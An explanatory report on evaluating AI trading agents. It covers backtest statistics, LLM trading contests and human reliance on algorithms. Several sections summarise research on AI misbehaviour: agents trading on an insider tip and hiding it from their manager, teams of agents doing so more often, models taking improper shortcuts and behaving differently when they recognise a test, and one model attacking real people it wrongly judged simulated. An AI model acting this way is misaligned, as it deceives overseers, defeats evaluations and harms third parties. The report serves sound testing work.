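Randomness can also cause false answers. A language model ranks possible next words and usually draws one at random, with higher-ranked words more likely. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested the effect on two downloadable models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using simple questions such as whether an equipment log with seven warnings contained more than five. In most cases, the sampling settings ruled out the wrong answer completely. In the other cases, 123 of 480 for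 Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, about one answer in five was false, even though the models often ranked the true answer higher.

One successful run of a trading scenario therefore proves little. An agent that sends a bad order in 2 percent of runs has an 82 percent chance of passing ten runs. A firm has to repeat each scenario many times and set a maximum share of bad orders. It can also make the model always choose its top-ranked word, which removes the variation caused by random word choice but leaves the model sensitive to wording.

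A new version of the model should restart the trials. ESMA's list doesn't mention language models, but a firm could hardly argue that replacing the part that chooses the trades leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. Even small updates can have large effects. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable on a task designed to tempt them into an improper shortcut. Version 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs and version 5.2 in 34 percent, though the paper describes these results as very tentative. The next update might make such shortcuts more common, so a firm should insist on a fixed version in its contract and run any replacement in shadow mode while the old version trades.

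### The insider tip

The best-known test of a trading agent's honesty is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a portfolio for a fictional firm. While the model was under pressure to perform, a colleague told it about an unannounced merger. In some runs, GPT-4 bought the shares and then concealed the tip when reporting to its manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

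Later researchers reused the scenario, with mixed results. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) built 149 prompts from it and found that most responses were refusals. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran it on seven downloadable models, with instructions ranging from ethical to ruthless and several kinds of pressure. It compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third made the trade.

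| Share of runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among runs with the trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked directly, among runs that hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |

These percentages may not hold for today's best agents, because the models tested were older and weaker and some of the instructions encouraged profit at almost any cost. The comparison between single agents and teams is more useful, because it suggests that a firm should test a chain of agents as a whole even if each agent has passed alone. Onyame and colleagues also trained the models on general examples of honesty, which greatly reduced the teams' rate of insider trades, but the resulting 37 percent is still far too high for a live account.

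Shkolnikov argues that such experiments don't show that a model has a deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt supplies both the role and the objective. In a rerun, telling the model to leave out the source of its information, rather than supplying only a motive, increased its preference for concealment by 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. But the preference was also stronger when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so it depended partly on whether the report could mislead anyone.

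An illegal trade is just as serious for a trading firm whether the model or the prompt led to it, but the cause affects the remedy because the firm can rewrite its prompts. The firm should test the agent together with its instructions and repeat the trial after changing them. A practical test is to plant a fake tip among the agent's messages during paper trading and compare its stated reasons for each trade with the log of what it read.

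### When the agent recognizes the test

A planted tip is good evidence only if the agent would treat a real one the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on those tests. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

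A model can consider that it may be in a test and then act no differently. Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, a smaller share than showed awareness, but up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for publishing little about how the choices changed. A model's output may not reveal its suspicion either. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

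Agents that know they are being tested may behave better or worse than they would in real work. When peralice added a line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior, the model's rate of improper shortcuts fell from 34 to 7 percent. A firm that saw only the lower figure would have been far too confident. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the reverse effect in an OpenAI study of six models. They obeyed warnings less often in a test than in roughly comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, probably because they often misjudged the test's purpose. Models obeyed 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about obeying warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

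OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that tests still helped to rank the models, because those with better scores also tended to behave better in real use. A firm can therefore use paper trading to choose between two agents, but it shouldn't assume that the winner will misbehave as rarely with real money as it did in the trials.

OpenAI also warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal a test. Paper trading accounts contain many such clues. For example, an order may fill instantly at the displayed price and leave the same shares on offer, unlike in a real market. The flaws that inflate an agent's profits may therefore also reveal that no money is at risk.

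The opposite mistake, treating a live account as a simulated one, could be more expensive. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that when the situation was recreated, the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A trading agent that moves from a paper account to a similar-looking live one could make the same mistake with a customer's savings.

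Shadow mode reduces the problem, because the agent receives real orders and real news. It works best when the agent only proposes an order and stops. If the agent must also manage the order afterwards, the firm has to simulate the fills, and the clues return. The live pilot has no simulated fills, so the firm should compare the agent's conduct there with its conduct in the earlier trials. If the agent traded cautiously on paper but takes larger risks in the pilot, the firm should stop the pilot even if the trades are profitable.

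## How much a trial period can prove

Whether 60 days of trading without trouble justify giving an agent more authority depends on what the firm wants to know. A 60-day trial is nearly useless for judging whether the strategy makes money. If the firm sends enough orders, the trial can show whether the agent executes them more cheaply than the old one. It can rule out frequent serious failures, but not rare ones.

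Whether the trades make money matters a great deal in judging a language-model agent that picks the stocks, but not in judging an execution algorithm, because a person has already chosen the trade.

### Is the strategy profitable?

Traders usually weigh profit against risk with the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of its returns (roughly, how far they stray from the average). A strategy that beats cash by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which most professional investors would be happy with.

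Good and bad spells partly cancel over a longer record, so the uncertainty about the average shrinks with the square root of the record's length. Dividing the average by its uncertainty gives the t-statistic:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers commonly look for a t of at least 2, because a worthless strategy produces a value that far from zero only about one time in 20. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it, and one with a true ratio of 0.5 needs 16. Even then, about half of such strategies fall short by chance. A strategy with a ratio of 1 needs nearly eight years to have an 80 percent chance of passing. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) uses a much stricter standard, 99.9 percent confidence, and gives 43 years for a ratio of 0.5.

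Sixty trading days are about a quarter of a year, so a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of only 0.5. Such a strategy finishes the trial ahead of cash 69 percent of the time, while a worthless one does so 50 percent of the time. Suppose one in ten of a firm's candidate strategies is that good and the rest are worthless. After a profitable trial, the chance that the firm has found a good one rises from 10 percent to 13 percent.

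A full-year trial proves more than a shorter one, but still not much. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) replayed periods of about a year with language-model agents. The 95 percent range for a typical run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, so a measured ratio of 1 could come from a true ratio anywhere between about −1 and 3.

Trading more often doesn't lengthen the record, because positions opened on the same day all depend on the same market. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two large groups of language-model agents that traded cryptocurrencies and found that margins of error based on individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow. In one group, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. That group traded for 21 days, so its thousands of agents did not provide thousands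 of independent tests.

Barton and colleagues also ran agents with identical instructions and found that their results differed by about $3,500. A firm can repeat this check cheaply by running two copies of the same agent in its trial. If the new agent beats the old one by less than the gap between the copies, the trial is very weak evidence that the new agent is better.

### The best of many backtests

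A backtest can cover ten years in an afternoon, but developers can also rerun it with slightly different settings, and each run is another chance to get a good result by luck. If they keep only the best version, they will probably keep one that is overfitted, meaning that it fits accidents of the past. The table shows the annual Sharpe ratio that the best of several worthless, independent versions reaches on average.

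| Versions tried | One year of data | Four years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a developer needs to try relatively few versions of a strategy to produce an impressive backtest. It also points out that analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors can't tell how much weight to give the result.

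David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio. First it estimates SR₀, the ratio that the best of *N* worthless versions would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here V is the variance of a Sharpe ratio estimate, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second step compares the observed ratio, SR, with that hurdle:

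DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1) × SR²/4)]

T is the number of returns, usually daily, and SR is measured over the same interval. The skewness g₃ is negative when extreme losses outweigh extreme gains, and the kurtosis g₄ is high when extreme returns in either direction are common. The result is a confidence level between 0 and 1.

Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a trading agent on one year of data, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5. If the developer had tested only that version, luck would produce a ratio that high about once in 160 tries. But the best of 100 versions with no skill would also be expected to reach about 2.5, so the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.5, and the backtest provides no evidence of skill.

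In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), with 545 recorded trials and 139 test days, one strategy needed a daily ratio above 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, to beat the result expected from luck alone. No strategy in the study came close.

The correction depends on an accurate count of the strategy versions that developers tested. They need to log every backtest, including the failures, because nobody can reconstruct the count afterwards. Versions that differ only slightly aren't independent, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an effective number of trials that is lower than the raw total.

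Bailey and López de Prado also derived a minimum track record length, the number of returns needed to show that a ratio exceeds some benchmark SR*:

Minimum length = 1 + [1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1) × SR²/4] × [z/(SR − SR*)]²

At 95 percent confidence (z = 1.645), a strategy with an annual ratio of 1 and normally distributed returns needs about 680 trading days, or 2.7 years, to show that its ratio is above zero. This is less than four years because the test is one-sided. If the returns include occasional large losses, with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 20, the strategy needs about 780 days. The formula does not account for the number of versions tried. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* warns against confusing the formula with the minimum backtest length, which does. To keep the expected best ratio among 100 worthless versions below 1, a developer needs about 6.4 years of data.

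### How backtested strategies fared later

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies from Quantopian, an online platform where members of the public wrote and tested trading algorithms. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* reports that backtest measures explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in later results. For annual returns, the relationship was negative.

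Part of this is noise in the later period, which lasted only about eight months. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect forecast of them would have explained only about 14 percent of the variation in measured ratios. The backtests still explained far less than that.

Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied a longer live record. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), they selected 215 products with enough data from a database of about 3,000 rule-based investment products. The average backtest lasted 10.7 years and the average live period 4.6 years. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median Sharpe ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, with a median deterioration of 73 percent. Overfitting probably explains only part of the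 decline, since banks also tend to launch a product after its style of investing has done well.

The drop means a trial should last much longer. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.20 reaches a t-statistic of 2 in less than three years, while one with a true ratio of 0.31 takes about 42 years.

### Does it execute more cheaply?

Execution costs are easier to study because each parent order provides a new measurement. Suppose a broker sends some orders to the old volume-weighted algorithm and others to a learned policy, and compares the average implementation shortfall. The number of orders that each algorithm needs is

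n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of cost per order and d is the saving the broker hopes to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real saving of that size. If costs vary by 50 basis points from order to order and the policy saves 2, then

n = 2 × 50² × 2.8² / 2² = 9,800

The trial needs 19,600 orders in total. Detecting a saving of 10 basis points would take only 392 orders per algorithm, while detecting a saving of 1 basis point would take 39,200.

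Whether a trial can gather enough orders depends mostly on who runs it. The clients in Beason and Wahal's sample averaged about 2,400 parent orders each over the whole sample period, an eighth of what the trial needs. Their provider, which handled every client's orders, could have gathered enough in about two weeks.

A smaller firm can reduce the noise instead. Much of the variation in shortfall comes from the whole market rising or falling while an order is in progress, and the firm can subtract that movement from each result. It can also compare each cost with a forecast based on the order's size and the stock's usual volatility. If these adjustments halve the standard deviation to 25 basis points, the trial needs 2,450 orders per algorithm.

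The formula assumes that both algorithms get equally difficult orders. Traders who choose the algorithm themselves usually don't divide orders that way. They might give the hardest orders to the algorithm they trust most, which then looks expensive. Many funds avoid this with an algo wheel, software that assigns orders to brokers' algorithms. FlexTrade's *HFM Best Practice 2020* (2020) describes a version in which the fund groups similar algorithms, such as all the volume-weighted ones. The trader chooses the group, and the wheel picks the broker at random. Apart from chance, differences in cost should then come from the brokers. FlexTrade sells such software, but medical trials rely on the same reasoning, as the company points out in *Beyond Broker Scorecards*.

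Markets Media's *As the Algo Wheel Turns* defines an algo wheel as automated routing that matches orders to algorithms by preset conditions, so not every wheel is an experiment. If those conditions send illiquid stocks to one broker, they reintroduce the bias. A fund doesn't have to put all its orders through the wheel, so it can keep such rules for unusual orders and randomize the rest.

Randomization also doesn't solve the problem of small samples. With 500 orders each, the measured costs of two identical algorithms will differ by more than 2 basis points about half the time. A fund that reviews eight brokers every quarter and rewards the cheapest may therefore be rewarding luck, just like a developer who keeps the best of eight backtests.

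### Will it fail badly?

If an agent has a constant chance *p* of failing on any day, its chance of getting through *n* days without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 60 days without a failure, the firm can say with 95 percent confidence that the daily risk is below about 5 percent, which could still mean about one serious failure a month.

To show that failures happen less than once a year, the firm needs about 756 trading days without one, or three years. To show that they happen less than once a decade, it needs 30 years. These figures assume that future days resemble the trial, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a crisis.

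Short tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Before 3,505 agents began trading with users' money in early 2026, their developers found that the agents invented trading rules. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports that changes to the surrounding software cut the rate of invented selling rules from 57 to 3 percent. Five independent checks would almost certainly reveal the fault at the 57 percent rate, but at 3 percent it takes about 100 checks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once.

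A bad strategy can also look excellent in a trial if its large losses are rare. Suppose an agent gains an average of 0.05 percent on ordinary days, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percent, but has a 1 in 500 chance each day of losing 40 percent. On average it loses 0.03 percent a day. Yet 89 percent of 60-day trials would contain no large loss. In those trials, the agent would gain steadily, by about 3 percent in total, and the average t-statistic would be 3.9, far above the usual threshold. The deflated Sharpe ratio wouldn't detect this risk either, because it estimates skewness from the same returns, which don't include a large loss.

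Real agents can show a similar pattern. Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 closed positions in their second group of agents, which mostly used paper accounts with live prices. Of those positions, 205 were liquidated, meaning they closed automatically after losses used up too much of their collateral. These liquidations were 3.2 percent of positions but accounted for 74 percent of gross losses.

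Liquidation rates varied widely with market conditions and agent settings. The rate was 0.7 percent in the calmest sixth of market conditions and 4.3 percent in the most volatile sixth. If liquidations were independent, a trial of 60 positions would see none about 66 percent of the time in the calmest conditions and 7 percent of the time in the most volatile. Trend-following agents at the highest trading frequency accounted for about 11 percent of positions but 62 percent of liquidations. Those at lower frequencies had no liquidations in 411 positions. If a firm tested these agents only at a lower frequency and then let customers choose the highest, its trial would greatly understate the risk of liquidation.

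Stress tests help because they create the rare event on purpose. Suppose a certain kind of crash happens on one day in 1,000, and the agent survives 300 varied simulations of it. By the same rule of three, its chance of failing in such a crash is below 1 percent, so the daily risk from that source is below 1 in 100,000. Establishing this from live trading alone would take about 1,200 years. The simulations have to vary, because running a deterministic algorithm 300 times on identical prices amounts to one test. They also have to be realistic, and they cover only the disasters that somebody thought of.

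In Wang's replay of the 2020 crash, the agents sold as the market fell and bought back late, a weakness that a test in a rising market would have missed. They traded without seeing company names or dates. On average they had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February, 14 percent at the bottom on 23 March, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A customer would have wanted to know about this weakness, even though no agent broke a limit or crashed its software.

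Neither kind of trial can rule out a disaster, so whoever sets the limits on position size and total losses should assume that one will happen.

### Language models that trade

In the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gives AI models real money to trade. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* covers its first season, in 2025, and Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* covers later contests in US technology stocks. Among the academic tests, *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) and *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) followed live markets, while *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed recent months after the models' training data ended.

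| Source | Traders and market | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protos | 6 models, cryptocurrencies | Just over two weeks | 4 lost money; ChatGPT lost 63% |
| Business Standard | 8 models in 4 contests, US technology stocks | Two weeks | 6 of 32 results in profit; about a third of the capital lost |
| Yu and colleagues | 21 models, 15 US stocks | 50 trading days | Best return 6.25%, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.64 |
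| Fan and colleagues | 6 models, Nasdaq-100 stocks | 1 October to 7 November 2025 | Best return 9.56%, against 1.87% for an index fund |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 models, 20 large US stocks | 82 trading days | 8 models beat the 0.4% from buying and holding; best return 2.5% |

The winners' records are weak evidence of skill. GPT-4.1's Sharpe ratio of 2.64 over 50 days in LiveTradeBench gives a t-statistic of 1.2, and the best of 21 independent traders with no skill would average a ratio of about 4.3 over the same period. GPT-4.1 also lost 34 percent in the same study's prediction market test. In AI-Trader, the best model gained 9.56 percent, but its returns were so volatile that luck alone had a standard deviation of about 8.5 percent, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 owed much of its standing to a single day, 10 October, when it moved money out of technology stocks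 while the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3 percent. One day is too little evidence to tell whether that was good judgment or luck.

The losses in Alpha Arena's stock contests are somewhat more informative. Six or fewer profits in 32 results would occur about once in 3,700 tries if the results were independent coin tosses, but they weren't independent because the models traded the same sector over the same short period. Still, losing a third of the money in two weeks shows dangerous risk-taking, whatever the models' long-run skill. Differences in behavior also show up quickly. Under the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

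Changing the test dates can reverse a ranking of agents. In StockBench, GPT-OSS-120B came last in the falling market of January to April 2025 and first in the rising market of May to August. *EvolveTrade* (2026) tested one fixed agent in three short windows in 2025 and got Sharpe ratios of 1.55, −1.66 and 5.88. Repeated runs within each window differed far less, so more runs on the same dates would have made each result look more precise without helping to predict the next month. Assumptions about how orders are filled can also change the ranking, and *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) found the largest change in a short, volatile test.

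Longer test histories include periods whose outcomes the models can remember from training. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduced FINSABER, a framework that uses data from 2000 to 2024 and corrects for several common biases, such as testing only companies that survived. But the models have read about most of those years. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, against 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury summarizes another study in which the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended.

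Wang's own benchmark is the most careful attempt so far to avoid both problems. It covers a rally in 2026, the bear market of 2022 and the crash and rebound of 2020, with 217 to 253 trading days in each. Every headline appears only after its publication time. A simple rule for trading on earnings news made 0.32 percent per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date alone, but lost 0.07 percent with the correct times and a realistic delay.

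Wang ran six models 91 times and measured alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent's exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. No run had a significant alpha, but the margin of error on a single run was so wide that alpha would have had to reach about 14 percent a year to be significant. The average over all the runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent range from −4.7 to 0.1, so these agents are unlikely to share a useful skill. Their trades did about as well as randomly chosen stocks from the same sector. The models were small or mid-size, however, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

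Barton and colleagues compared stronger models, including Claude Fable 5, on 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. However, those situations came from only seven days, which is too few to rule out a valuable difference.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's paper-trading account gained 34.5 percent between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4 percent. If the account's returns typically differed from the fund's by 25 percentage points a year, one standard deviation of luck over that period would be about 17 points, so a 20-point lead isn't conclusive. The account also ran on fixed fallback rules, which favored stocks that had recently risen. The researchers tested the language-model versions only in replays afterwards, so the account's record is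 mainly evidence about the rules.

Some newer benchmarks have no fixed end date. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced one that was two months old at publication, and *LiveMACE* (2026) describes another, in which agents decide every four hours and can't reset their accounts. Such records will eventually be long enough to judge an unchanging strategy, but language models rarely stay unchanged for that long. When GPT-4.1 won the stock test in LiveTradeBench, OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which also competed. By the time a model has the four-year record that a Sharpe ratio of 1 requires, its maker will probably have replaced it several times.

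Testing whether an agent follows instructions is much quicker. Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, telling it to hold 30 percent cash in uncertain or falling markets, and compared six pairs of runs with and without the rule. With the rule, the agent held less in stocks in all six pairs, by an average of 30 percentage points. A firm can learn within weeks whether an agent follows such a rule, and can judge the rule's merits itself.

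## How traders come to rely on algorithms and when they override them

An agent's record is usually too short or too noisy to show how good the agent is, so traders have to decide how much to rely on it while they are still unsure. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance, where people reject useful automation, "disuse". Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

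Trust in an agent is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability at the task. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. A trader may trust an algorithm and still work an order by hand because setting up the algorithm takes too long. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that people's reported trust can differ from their actual reliance. A firm that wants to know how much its traders rely on an agent should therefore count their overrides rather than survey them.

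Lee and See add that trust should be specific to the function and the moment. Suppose an algorithm costs 5 basis points on large stocks and 40 on small ones, while a skilled trader costs 7 and 25. If nine orders in ten are for large stocks, the algorithm averages 8.5 basis points and the trader 8.8. A desk that looks only at these averages gives every order to the algorithm and pays 8.5 basis points, when it could pay 7 by giving the small stocks to the trader.

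### What a trader can observe

Lee and See group the evidence about an automated system under performance (its track record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do).

An algorithm's purpose is the easiest thing to check and perhaps the easiest to forget. A trader who wants to sell quickly because they expect bad news at noon has chosen the wrong tool if they use an all-day volume-weighted algorithm, however good its record. Understanding the algorithm's process helps when conditions change. For example, a trader who knows that it uses historical volume can predict trouble on a day with unusual volume. The algorithm's record is the hardest to interpret, because trading costs vary so much from order to order that 50 orders are rarely enough to show which of two good algorithms is better.

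According to Lee and See, trust that depends on one kind of evidence tends to be fragile. A trader who knows only an algorithm's track record cannot tell whether a bad week comes from bad luck or a broken algorithm.

A language-model agent can explain its own process, but people may find the explanation more convincing than they should. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that explanations can increase reliance on AI without making the person and the AI together more accurate, particularly when people follow wrong advice. Interfaces that make people think before accepting advice reduce this problem, but users find them less convenient.

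### Why the experiments disagree

The best-known experiments on under-reliance are the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which had 2,367 participants. Participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by airline passengers, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Depending on their group, participants first saw the accuracy of the model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's (usually their own) would determine their bonus.

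People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the forecasts about students and 90 to 97 percent larger in those about airlines. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better, yet those 741 were among the least likely to bet on it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

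The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They told 288 people that a model's forecasts of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose to use the model, but 76 percent did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A later study with 816 people varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

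| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the finding that people rely more on an algorithm when they can make small adjustments to it. A broker could therefore get traders to accept a good algorithm by, for example, letting them vary its pace slightly. But the model in these experiments was better than the participants, so more reliance was always an improvement. Letting traders make small adjustments might increase their reliance on a bad algorithm just as much.

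Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but the researchers attributed it to an algorithm for some and to other people for the rest. They then measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

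On average, people moved their guesses 45 percent of the way toward advice from an algorithm and 30 percent of the way toward advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 if the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if it came from other people. In another experiment, with 403 people, 88 percent preferred betting on an algorithm to betting on another participant, and 66 percent preferred it to betting on themselves.

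These findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues tested people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the earlier experiments, people without that experience also favored the model or were indifferent. People are also less willing to replace their own judgment with an algorithm's than to replace a stranger's. Expertise also affects how much people rely on algorithms. The 70 US national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested gave little weight to any advice, and they forecast less accurately than lay people who had received the algorithm's advice. Traders are experts who compare an algorithm with their own judgment and see its mistakes every day, so these experiments suggest that under-reliance should be common among them.

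People may react less strongly to mistakes in financial markets, because even good decisions often lose money. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) describes the evidence from finance as mixed and reports that Germann and Merkle (2022) found no strong preference for either algorithms or humans. In that experiment on delegated investing, participants repeatedly chose between an algorithm and a human fund manager, the participant who scored best on a financial test. With equal fees, 56 percent chose the algorithm at the start and 63 percent at the end. They punished poor results about equally whether the algorithm or the human had produced them. Even a perfectly informed investor would have picked the worse-paying asset 30 percent of the time, so one mistake revealed little about a manager's skill. The participants still judged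 managers by results rather than by the quality of each decision, so they were slow to recognize skill.

The prospect of losing money can also make people less willing to use an algorithm that is demonstrably better than a human expert, according to *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (2024).

### Reliance on AI in financial decisions

Attitudes toward financial AI may be changing quickly. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study of 3,600 Americans, which found that investors preferred human expertise for these predictions. By 2026, over-reliance on AI was the larger worry.

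Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two providers of funds that tracked the same index. One provider always left the investor with more money after fees, but it was hard to work out which. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen provider. The chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

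Telling participants that a bank provided the chatbot and would profit from their choice made no measurable difference. Lay people paid a commission to promote a provider were less persuasive than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points for the better provider and 13.6 for the worse. Participants in this experiment relied on advice because it was well argued rather than because it was good. A customer who approves an agent's trades because its reasons sound good is likewise relying on how well the agent argues.

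Lambrecht and colleagues tested whether execution by default works better than advice. Over ten weeks, participants managed a portfolio that started with £50. One group received advice from an algorithm, a second let the algorithm carry out its own choices unless they overruled it, and a third had no help. On a measure of welfare that accounts for each person's attitude to risk, the group with default execution was almost £7.50 better off than the group without help. In the last week, 38 percent of investors without help held only cash, compared with 25 percent of those with advice and 0.4 percent of those with default execution.

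People with default execution also checked their accounts most often, and a substantial share of their visits ended with them confirming the algorithm's choice. However, the algorithm's choices were optimal by construction. If the algorithm had been faulty, the same inertia would have kept people in a bad portfolio.

Experts can come close to calibrated trust under good conditions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 expert players with 16 AI agents in a question-answering game. The players missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to use a correct AI suggestion and followed misleading suggestions in 1.7 percent of cases. Quiz questions have definite answers, though, while a trader may never learn whether a different choice would have been cheaper.

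### Discipline and simple models on trading floors

In *High-frequency trader subjectivity* (2017), the sociologists Christian Borch and Ann-Christina Lange drew on interviews with high-frequency traders and observations of their work. They found that automation hadn't removed emotion from trading. Traders became attached to their algorithms and saw leaving them alone as a discipline they had to practice.

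Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 independent trades a day, each with a 51 percent chance of winning $10 and a 49 percent chance of losing $10. It earns an average of $200 a day, with a standard deviation of about $316, so it loses money on roughly one day in four. A trader who switches it off after every losing day will keep interrupting a profitable strategy.

Kristian Bondo Hansen's *The virtue of simplicity* (2020) describes how specialists in machine learning for finance choose their models. The people Hansen interviewed followed Ockham's razor, the principle of adding nothing unnecessary, partly to keep their models interpretable and under human control. Choosing a simple model can make financial sense even when a complex one performs better. Suppose the complex model saves 0.5 basis points an order, but traders who don't understand it override it wrongly on 10 percent of orders, losing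 8 basis points each time. Those overrides cost an average of 0.8 basis points an order, so the simple model is 0.3 basis points cheaper if traders leave it alone.

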